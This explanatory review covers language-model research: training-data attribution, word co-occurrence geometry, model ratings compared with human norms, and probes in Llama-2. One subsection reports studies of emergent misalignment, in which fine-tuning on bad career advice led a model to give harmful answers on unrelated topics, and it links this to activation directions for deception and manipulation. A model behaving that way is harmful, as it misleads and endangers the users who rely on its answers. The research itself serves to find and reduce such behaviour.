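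| Method | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | +0.41% |
| Gecko, which compares texts by meaning | 79% | +0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| TrackStar | 50% | +0.90% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% |

TrackStar's sentences raised the probability more than sentences that state the fact. Many of them mentioned only one of the names involved, or made a common answer such as "English" more likely in general. But an extra step at the end of training measures how much a sentence can still change a finished model. If the model learned a fact early on, another sentence stating it will have little effect, even if similar sentences were decisive at the time. TRAK did far better when it had to search only about 300 candidates for each fact, so its failure suggests that small tests can overstate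 how well a method works.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to establish which facts depended on which sentences. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that mention both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mention only one name. They examined the facts that only the first model had learned. Both names appeared in at most 35% of the ten most influential sentences in one corpus, and at most 26% in Wikipedia. With a method closely related to EK-FAC, two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the names.

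So the claim that factual answers draw on documents containing the fact needs some qualification. Documents about only one of the names may also matter, or the methods may be ranking them too high. Model size could matter too, because Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer. Results for grammar varied just as much. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top examples showed the right construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best influence method reached 30%, while BM25 reached 100%.

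In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one cause of such failures is having many source documents for the same fact. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so the only possible sources were documents they had written. TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had fifty. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

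The trouble lies partly in the loss. If *p* is the probability the model gives to a token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*:

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\;\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

Once the model predicts a function's output with a probability of 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient at that token a hundredfold. The token that states the fact then contributes very little, and the document's other tokens outweigh it. Yu and colleagues instead used the loss on the right, which lacks the factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the two changes raised the share of recovered sources by 35 to 72 percentage points. Changing the loss also improved results in a retraining test with real facts.

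Because the methods give conflicting results, someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim about whose data shaped a model, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns. That would matter if, for instance, payments to authors depended on the scores.

### Finding the source of harmful behaviour

Developers also want to know which training examples make a model behave badly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of general questions were harmful, as judged by another language model.

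They scored each example by its estimated influence on the harmful answers, removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned the model again. They did twelve runs for each condition. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect.

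The scores thus contain information that is not obvious from the text of the examples, but they did not trace the misalignment to a few examples. Even the low-influence examples produced a misaligned model when Paulo and colleagues trained on them alone. Such a model also gave bad career advice less often, so the scores probably measure, in part, how well an example teaches the narrow task. Scores computed with one model worked less well for choosing another model's training data.

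A method that scores whole answers can also pick out training examples that match a harmful answer's subject rather than the trait that makes it harmful. *Concept Influence* (2026) addresses this by measuring each example's effect on a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait, instead of on the loss.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked further back, to pretraining. In the activations of four models, they found directions that fine-tuning on harmful data strengthens, including ones related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a normal model along just one of these directions made up to 62% of its answers harmful. When they searched a million web documents for those most strongly linked to the directions, the top results were often stories about villains and domination. A model may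 therefore have learned to imitate such characters before it was fine-tuned on bad advice, although confirming this would require pretraining a model without the stories.

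## Why the months form a circle: word co-occurrence and the geometry of vectors

Training-data tracing ranks individual documents, but some of what a language model learns depends on the whole corpus. For example, a model's vectors for the twelve month names, plotted in a suitable plane, lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports this circle in Gemma 2 2B and in static word vectors, which have one fixed list of numbers per word, and derives it from counts of which words appear near each other.

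The plane comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions, called principal components, in which a set of vectors varies most. A plot of the first two components keeps as much of the variation as a two-dimensional plot can.

### From counts to vectors

Two words co-occur when they appear within the same short stretch of text. Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, for the 25,000 most frequent words. Their window reached 16 words in each direction and gave closer pairs more weight. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the share of these weighted pairs that consists of words *i* and *j*, and *P*ᵢ the share of word *i*. If words fell at random, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from this, and Karkada and colleagues use a close substitute, *M*:

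$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} \;\approx\; M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

If "ski" and "December" appeared together three times as often as expected by chance, their PMI would be ln 3, or about 1.1, and *M* would be 1. Both measures are 0 for words that co-occur at exactly the chance rate. *M* is easier to work with because it stays between −2 and 2, whereas PMI is minus infinity for words that never appear together.

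The program word2vec, from 2013, learns static word vectors by moving the vectors of neighbouring words closer together and those of unrelated words apart. Karkada and other co-authors had shown in 2025 that, to a good approximation, this makes the dot product of any two word vectors match *M*. Vectors with a few hundred entries can't match a table of 25,000 by 25,000 exactly, and the best approximation uses the table's top eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that the table, used as a matrix, only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If φ_μ is the eigenvector with the μ-th largest eigenvalue λ_μ, word *i* has the coordinates

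$$w_{i\mu} = \phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

The counts therefore determine how the vectors lie relative to each other. Karkada and colleagues calculated their static vectors from this formula instead of running word2vec, so their results for these vectors test the assumptions about the counts more than they test the training.

### From a repeating pattern to a circle

In the months' part of the table, each entry depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are, so the entry for March and April is about the same as the one for September and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes the entry.

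Multiplying a list of numbers by such a table replaces each month's number with a weighted sum of the numbers around it, and the weights are the same for every month. Suppose the numbers follow a cosine over the year, so that a month at angle θ has the number cos θ. The two months at an angle *a* before and after it have equal weights, and their numbers add up to

$$\cos(\theta - a) + \cos(\theta + a) = 2\cos a\,\cos\theta$$

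For each distance this is cos θ times a constant, so the whole weighted sum is also a constant times cos θ, which makes the cosine an eigenvector. The sine is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Each month therefore has one coordinate proportional to cos θ and one proportional to sin θ, which together place it on a circle.

The four seasons make a small enough example to calculate by hand. Suppose *M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

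$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

To get the coordinates below, we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue.

| Eigenvector before scaling | Eigenvalue | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 0.69 for every season |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Winter 0.67, summer −0.67, others 0 |
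| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Spring 0.67, autumn −0.67, others 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 | Winter and summer 0.27, others −0.27 |

The first coordinate is 0.69 for every season, so it doesn't separate them. The next two put the seasons on a circle of radius 0.67. The last one raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle slightly into a saddle shape. The dot products are also correct; for example, winter and spring give 0.69² − 0.27², or about 0.4.

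With twelve months there are more waves, but the calculation is the same. In the Wikipedia counts, *M* falls roughly exponentially with the gap Δ between two months, as exp(−Δ/σ). If we measure time so that a year has length 2, and treat the calendar as having many evenly spaced words, the wave that repeats *n* times a year has a size proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

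This shrinks as *n* grows, so the wave with one cycle per year is the largest and produces the circle. The faster waves add ripples.

Historical years such as 1776 form a line instead of a loop. The eigenvectors of their co-occurrence table are still waves, but the ends of the line change the frequencies, so the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The first two components trace an open arc, and later ones add ripples to it.

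Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the counts, not the vectors, so the predicted curves could easily have been wrong. The curves matched the shapes in the static vectors and in Gemma's activations well. They usually did not match the overall scale, because the simple version of the theory assumes that *M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The static vectors for years also have kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the symmetry breaks down. This is further evidence that the counts shape the curve.

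*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry. For example, its theory reproduces a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in large language models.

### Erasing the months' own counts

The months can form a circle even without the influence of phrases such as "between March and April". Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting *P*ᵢⱼ to *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ for every pair of months, which makes all those entries of *M* zero. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, although it changes only the entries for pairs of months and leaves the counts for other words intact. With vectors of 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the erased values.

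The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable *t*, the time of year. A word *i* that peaks at time *t*ᵢ has the probability

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t - t_i)\big]$$

where *g* is highest at zero and falls towards the opposite season. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words then depends only on the gap between their peaks. The same waves are therefore eigenvectors of a much larger table, in which the months are just twelve of the rows.

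Suppose there are 1,000 seasonal words spread evenly over the year, and *M* for two of them is 0.5 times the cosine of the angle between their peaks. The yearly wave then has an eigenvalue of 250. Setting the months' 12-by-12 block to zero can change an eigenvalue by at most 3, so the wave barely changes and the months keep their places on it. This works only if the vectors have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, because vectors with enough entries could also reproduce the zeros.

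Karkada and colleagues also calculated vectors from a small table containing only the months and ten highly seasonal words, with the months' own entries still set to zero, and the months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were out of order. All these tests altered a table of counts, so they don't directly show what a language model would learn from text altered in the same way. They do suggest that someone tracing the sources of a model's knowledge of the calendar should expect to find pages about seasonal topics such as skiing.

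### Analogies and categories

The best-known property of static word vectors is that the vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a model in which every word has a list of attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Each attribute α is +1 or −1 and multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by a factor *F* that doesn't depend on their other attributes. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

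$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \sum_k \log F_k\big(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Suppose the factor for royalty is 1.5 when two words agree on it and 0.5 when they differ, and the factors for gender are 1.2 and 0.8. The logarithm of the royalty factor is −0.14 + 0.55 α₁α₂, where α₁ and α₂ are the two words' values for royalty. Only the second term depends on the words, and it gives each word a royalty coordinate of √0.55 = 0.74 or −0.74. The same calculation gives 0.45 or −0.45 for gender.

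| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.74 | −0.45 |
| Man | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| Woman | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| Queen | 0.74 | 0.45 |

"King" minus "man" plus "woman" is (0.74 + 0.74 − 0.74, −0.45 + 0.45 + 0.45), which is (0.74, 0.45), the vector for "queen". Without the logarithm, the table would also contain terms for combinations of attributes, such as being both royal and female, and these don't cancel. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia counts with a standard set of 19,544 analogies, and vectors based on the logarithm did better than those based on the plain ratio *P*ᵢⱼ/(*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

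The analogies also survived when Korchinski and colleagues erased the co-occurrences of the pairs that define them, such as "king" with "queen". As with the months, the erased entries were a tiny part of the table, and other words still carried the information about gender. The model is a great simplification, though, and does not account for a word like "bank", whose meanings have different attributes.

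Categories produce a branching pattern instead of a circle. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that links each noun to a more general one, as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". They found that words co-occur less the farther apart they are in this tree. Suppose *M* is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for "bird" with "fish" and for "flower" with "tree", and 0.1 for an animal with a plant. Leaving out the eigenvector with equal entries for all four words, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2, and its eigenvector separates animals from plants. Two more eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.6, separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The same values produced a circle in the seasons example because they were arranged differently in *M*.

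Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from broad groups to narrow ones, holds for full binary trees that also include the general words. They then tested many 15-word trees from WordNet. The main components of both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the predicted ones substantially better than with shuffled words. Kiho Park and others had earlier explained a similar geometry as a requirement for changing one concept in a model without disturbing others. Since co-occurrence alone produces nearly the same geometry, finding it in a model is not evidence of a special mechanism for categories.

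### Does a model use the circle?

Even if the circle follows from word counts, a model might not use it to produce its answers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use such circles in calendar arithmetic, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
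|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it did about as well on the arithmetic as random guessing, which would get 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. Having the circles is therefore not enough to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle and watched the answer. They first reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components. On these they trained a linear probe whose target for day number α was the point *c*(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). Then they replaced the activation *h* with

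$$h^* = \bar h + B\,\big(c(\alpha') - \bar c\big)$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation over all the prompts, *c̄* is its position in the circle's plane, α′ is a different day, and *B* converts positions in the plane back into activations. At that token and layer, the new activation contains nothing specific to the prompt except a point on the circle.

In early layers, this moved the models' preference from the old answer to the new one almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The results were clearest for weekdays. Engels and colleagues also tried points all over the plane in Mistral 7B, and the answers indicated that the angle encodes the day. This is good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add two days by moving around it.

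At least one model adds differently. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, located the step where Llama-3.1-8B combines the starting month with the number of months to add. This happens at the last token in layer 18, but their probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its mechanism for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The circle thus represents the month in the question and, later, the month in the answer, but the model does the addition in a different representation.

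It is also unclear whether the positions between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B. However, clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as far as clock times did.

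Gupta and colleagues then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size out of the ring's plane changed it by more than an hour. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

This is compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts positions only for words in the vocabulary. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates filled in the curve between the months.

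### Words whose meaning depends on context

"May" doesn't fit on the circle of static vectors, because the word is also a common verb and its single vector has to cover both uses. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the principal components. In Gemma 2 2B, the point for "May" is also out of place in every layer if the prompt is only that word. But if the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades as the activations pass through the layers. The theory can't explain this correction, since it gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Nava and Wyart avoided the problem by excluding ambiguous words from their trees.

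Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) brought the theory closer to language models in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They studied a table of which words ever follow which contexts in the training text, and found that next-word training produces vectors based on the table's main components, learning the largest first. However, their analysis assumes that each context's vector can be adjusted freely during training, whereas a transformer has to compute it from the words.

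*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that average attention between words correlates strongly with their co-occurrence. This may help explain why word counts affect the geometry in transformers so strongly. But an average over the corpus can't describe how a transformer processes "May" in a particular sentence.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much context affects the activations for days of the week, using web excerpts of 16 tokens that ended in the name of a day. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the ring's radius from their centre. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. The preceding text moved all seven points in roughly the same way, and once they subtracted this common shift, the typical distance fell to 0.23 times the radius. Co-occurrence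 counts can account for the ring that remains, but they can't predict the shift, because they combine all the contexts in which a word appears.

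## What text teaches a model about concepts, compared with human ratings

Word counts are enough to put the months in calendar order. They also contain other information, such as how big animals are and how dangerous different sports are. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this information they could recover from static word vectors.

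The distance between two word vectors measures only general similarity. But dolphins and alligators are similar in size and very different in how dangerous they are, so one number can't describe both comparisons. Grand and colleagues therefore took the line from "small" to "large" and measured how far along it each animal's vector *w* lies:

$$\text{size}(w) = w\cdot\frac{v_{\text{large}} - v_{\text{small}}}{\lVert v_{\text{large}} - v_{\text{small}}\rVert}$$

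To avoid relying on a single pair of words, the researchers averaged the nine differences between "large", "big" and "huge" on one side and "small", "little" and "tiny" on the other. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, and had 25 people rate the items in each.

The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.47. Individual correlations included 0.94 for the gender of first names and −0.15 for the cost of cities. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain most of the failures, because the average ratings from two halves of the group typically correlated at 0.94. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each line between two opposites, the median fell to 0.06, so the information comes from the difference between the opposites.

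### Ratings for several thousand words

Researchers can also ask a language model for ratings directly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares such ratings with two sets of word norms, which are human ratings for large numbers of words.

The Glasgow Norms contain ratings of 5,553 words by 829 people. Xu and colleagues used seven of the scales: valence (good or bad), arousal (exciting or calm), dominance (how much control the word makes a person feel), size, gender, concreteness and imageability (how easy something is to picture). The Lancaster Norms measure how strongly people experience a concept through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. For the Lancaster scales, Xu and colleagues used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets.

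Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro nearly the same instructions as the human raters, and ran each model four times. Questions about how much "you" experience a concept produced replies that the model had no body, so they changed "you" to "human beings". The models' ratings were therefore estimates of other people's experience, while the human raters described their own.

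The simpler of the two comparisons ranks all the words on one scale at a time, first by the model's average rating and then by the human average, and correlates the two rankings. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for valence and concreteness and 0.91 for imageability. Across the models, correlations were generally lower for the senses and for bodily actions, but GPT-4's correlations for touch (0.76) and for actions of the hand and arm (0.66) were higher than its correlation for arousal (0.64).

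A low correlation could mean that people disagree with each other, which averages hide. Xu and colleagues therefore compared each run of a model with individual raters, and those raters with each other. The table counts the scales on which a model's similarity to individual raters was not significantly lower than the raters' similarity to each other.

| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
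| Seven non-sensory scales | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Six senses | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five parts of the body | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can meet this standard with an imperfect copy of people's shared opinion and no information about how people differ. Suppose each person's ratings combine the shared opinion with individual variation, and two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.49. A perfect copy of the shared opinion would have a correlation of √0.49 = 0.7 with each person. A model with a correlation of only 0.7 to the shared opinion would reach 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, as good as another person. This probably explains why GPT-4's valence ratings were closer to individual people's than those people's were to each other. The shared opinion also depends on who the raters are, and the Glasgow raters came from one university's community and averaged about 22 years old.

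### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses several scales at once. It calculates the distance between each pair of words in the human ratings, does the same for the model's ratings, and correlates the two lists of distances. The invented ratings below use three words and two senses.

| Word | People: smell | People: taste | Model: smell | Model: taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
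| Pasta | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Noodles | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Roses | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The distance between two words is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. In the human ratings, pasta and noodles differ by 1 on each scale, so they are √(1 + 1) = 1.41 apart.

| Pair | People: distance | People: rank | Model: distance | Model: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.41 | 1 | 2.24 | 2 |
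| Noodles and roses | 4.24 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Pasta and roses | 4.47 | 3 | 3.61 | 3 |

With *n* pairs and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each pair, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(1+1+0)}{3\,(9-1)} = 0.5$$

The model ranks the three words for taste exactly as people do, so the word-by-word correlation for taste is 1. But its ratings put noodles closer to roses than to pasta, and you can't see this by comparing one scale at a time. In the real analysis, each comparison used at least 50 words, and therefore at least 1,225 pairs. Xu and colleagues first rescaled the ratings so that no scale counted more just because its numbers varied more.

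Xu and colleagues summarise the results as a decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor properties, but the RSA results differ between the two companies' models. For the OpenAI models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory scales, and about 0.2 lower for bodily actions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no significant difference between them. The well-supported result is that models did best on the non-sensory scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that text describes movements less often than sensations, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The ratings are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

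### Models trained with images

Of the four models, GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text. If images caused their improvement over GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the improvement should be largest on scales related to vision. Xu and colleagues correlated people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. Across the 18 scales, the strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variance in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

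This is suggestive, but the models in each pair differ in many other ways, and the companies have published few details of their training. Two other results make images a less convincing explanation. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, and found a correlation of −0.08 between its ratings for vision and people's.

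### Choosing the odd one out

Ratings require the researcher to choose the scales in advance. In an odd-one-out test, a person or model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, using any criterion. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which belong together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

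Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used 1,854 everyday objects. These form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, of which 12,340 people had already judged about 4.7 million. Du and colleagues collected the same number of judgements from GPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They then gave each object a vector *x* and adjusted the vectors to predict the choices. The probability that objects *i* and *j* stay together, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

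$$P(i,j \mid k) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose a food dimension contributes 2 to the dot product of any two foods or drinks, and a drink dimension adds 1 for any two drinks. Among tomato, milk and a table, tomato and milk have a dot product of 2 and the other pairs 0, so the table is the odd one out with a probability of e²/(e² + 2) = 0.79. If wine replaces the table, the vectors for tomato and milk stay the same, but milk and wine have a dot product of 3 and the other pairs 2, so tomato becomes the most likely odd one out, at 0.58.

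Vector entries cannot be negative, and the fitting procedure keeps most of them close to zero, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. Du and colleagues named the dimensions by looking at the objects with the highest values on each one.

| | People | Gemini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Photographs | Photographs | Names and definitions |
| New choices that the vectors predict (chance is 33.3%) | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
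| Estimated limit, given inconsistent choices | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Dimensions that were easy to name, out of 66 | 62 | 57 | 60 |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | – | 42 | 31 |

Earlier work had found 66 dimensions for people, and Du and colleagues kept that number for the models because adding more improved the predictions very little, so the match in number is not a discovery. The names given to the dimensions are better evidence, because a control with random vectors produced no interpretable dimensions.

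People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. The models also had narrower categories, such as vegetables, livestock and headwear. Only people had dimensions for colours such as red and white, and GPT-3.5 also lacked dimensions for shape. Some of this difference comes from the test, since a definition of an umbrella doesn't include the colour of the one in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the actual pictures made a language model's choices more like people's.

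### Written knowledge and prompted answers

A model could rate "rose" highly for smell just because many people have written about the scent of roses. This makes the results harder to use as evidence about bodily experience, though it isn't a problem for a study of what text contains. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already encodes. If language encodes a lot of it, a text-only model doesn't show what concepts would be like without the senses.

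The models' training data may also include the norms, which are available online. Xu and colleagues repeated some comparisons using other norms and mostly got similar correlations, although Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15. Those norms are public too, so the check can't rule out memorisation.

Another objection is that answers to a prompt are not internal representations. Du and colleagues compared the two for 48 objects in open models. The similarities implied by Llama 3.1's choices correlated at 0.55 with the similarities between its internal vectors. For Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, the correlation was 0.38, but its internal vectors came only from the part that processes images. In both models, the choices resembled people's more closely than the internal vectors did.

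A model's similarity judgments can also change with the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared how similar objects appeared to be in several tasks, including listing an object's properties and choosing the odd one out. People's results were largely consistent across tasks, but GPT-3's similarities in one task sometimes explained less than half of the variance in its similarities in another.

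Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar problem in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, the best average correlation with people was 0.76, against an estimated limit of 0.87, and larger models generally did better. The models also listed properties for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues sorted these properties into four kinds and correlated how often models and people listed each kind for each word. No model exceeded 0.38, against an estimated limit of 0.97, and larger models did no better. The models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other inner states. Ratings therefore make a model's use of concepts look more like people's than it is.

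A model's ratings can also understate what it has learned. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and evaluated it on 1,572. Its RSA correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model must already have contained much of the relevant information. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations, but they measured only its ratings. The model may instead have learned to express what it knew as numbers on these scales. Training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped much less, and didn't help at all on 5 of the 11 scales.

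Chlapanis and colleagues analyzed two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into learned directions. For most scales, they found a direction whose strength correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even for senses on which the models' own ratings were poor. They chose the best match from many candidates, which inflates these correlations, and some of the directions also responded to words unrelated to the scale.

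## Reading a map of the world from Llama-2: probes and their controls

Text also contains information about where things are and when they happened. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models thousands of place names and predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. When plotted, the predictions formed a recognisable world map. They took this as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics about words.

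### From names to coordinates

Their largest dataset has 39,585 places around the world. Five others cover places in the United States and in New York City, historical figures with their year of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and newspaper headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token. This gave a table *A* with one row per name and between 4,096 and 8,192 columns, depending on the model. With the true coordinates or dates in a second table *Y*, the probe's weights are

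$$\hat W = \underset{W}{\arg\min}\; \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Each prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the activations. The second term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on roughly a fifth of the names, which it had not seen in training. To prevent leaks, they never split one artist's works between the training and test sets.

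The table gives the R² on the test names.

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines, publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did hardly any better than a linear one, so a weighted sum of the activations can extract most of the information they contain about place and time.

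Gurnee and Tegmark point out how a probe could produce a map that isn't in the model. Suppose the activations contain only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe for latitude can give "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Kenya" a weight of 0, which places Lyon about right. The activations encode which country Lyon is in, but the countries' locations are only in the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted to known coordinates.

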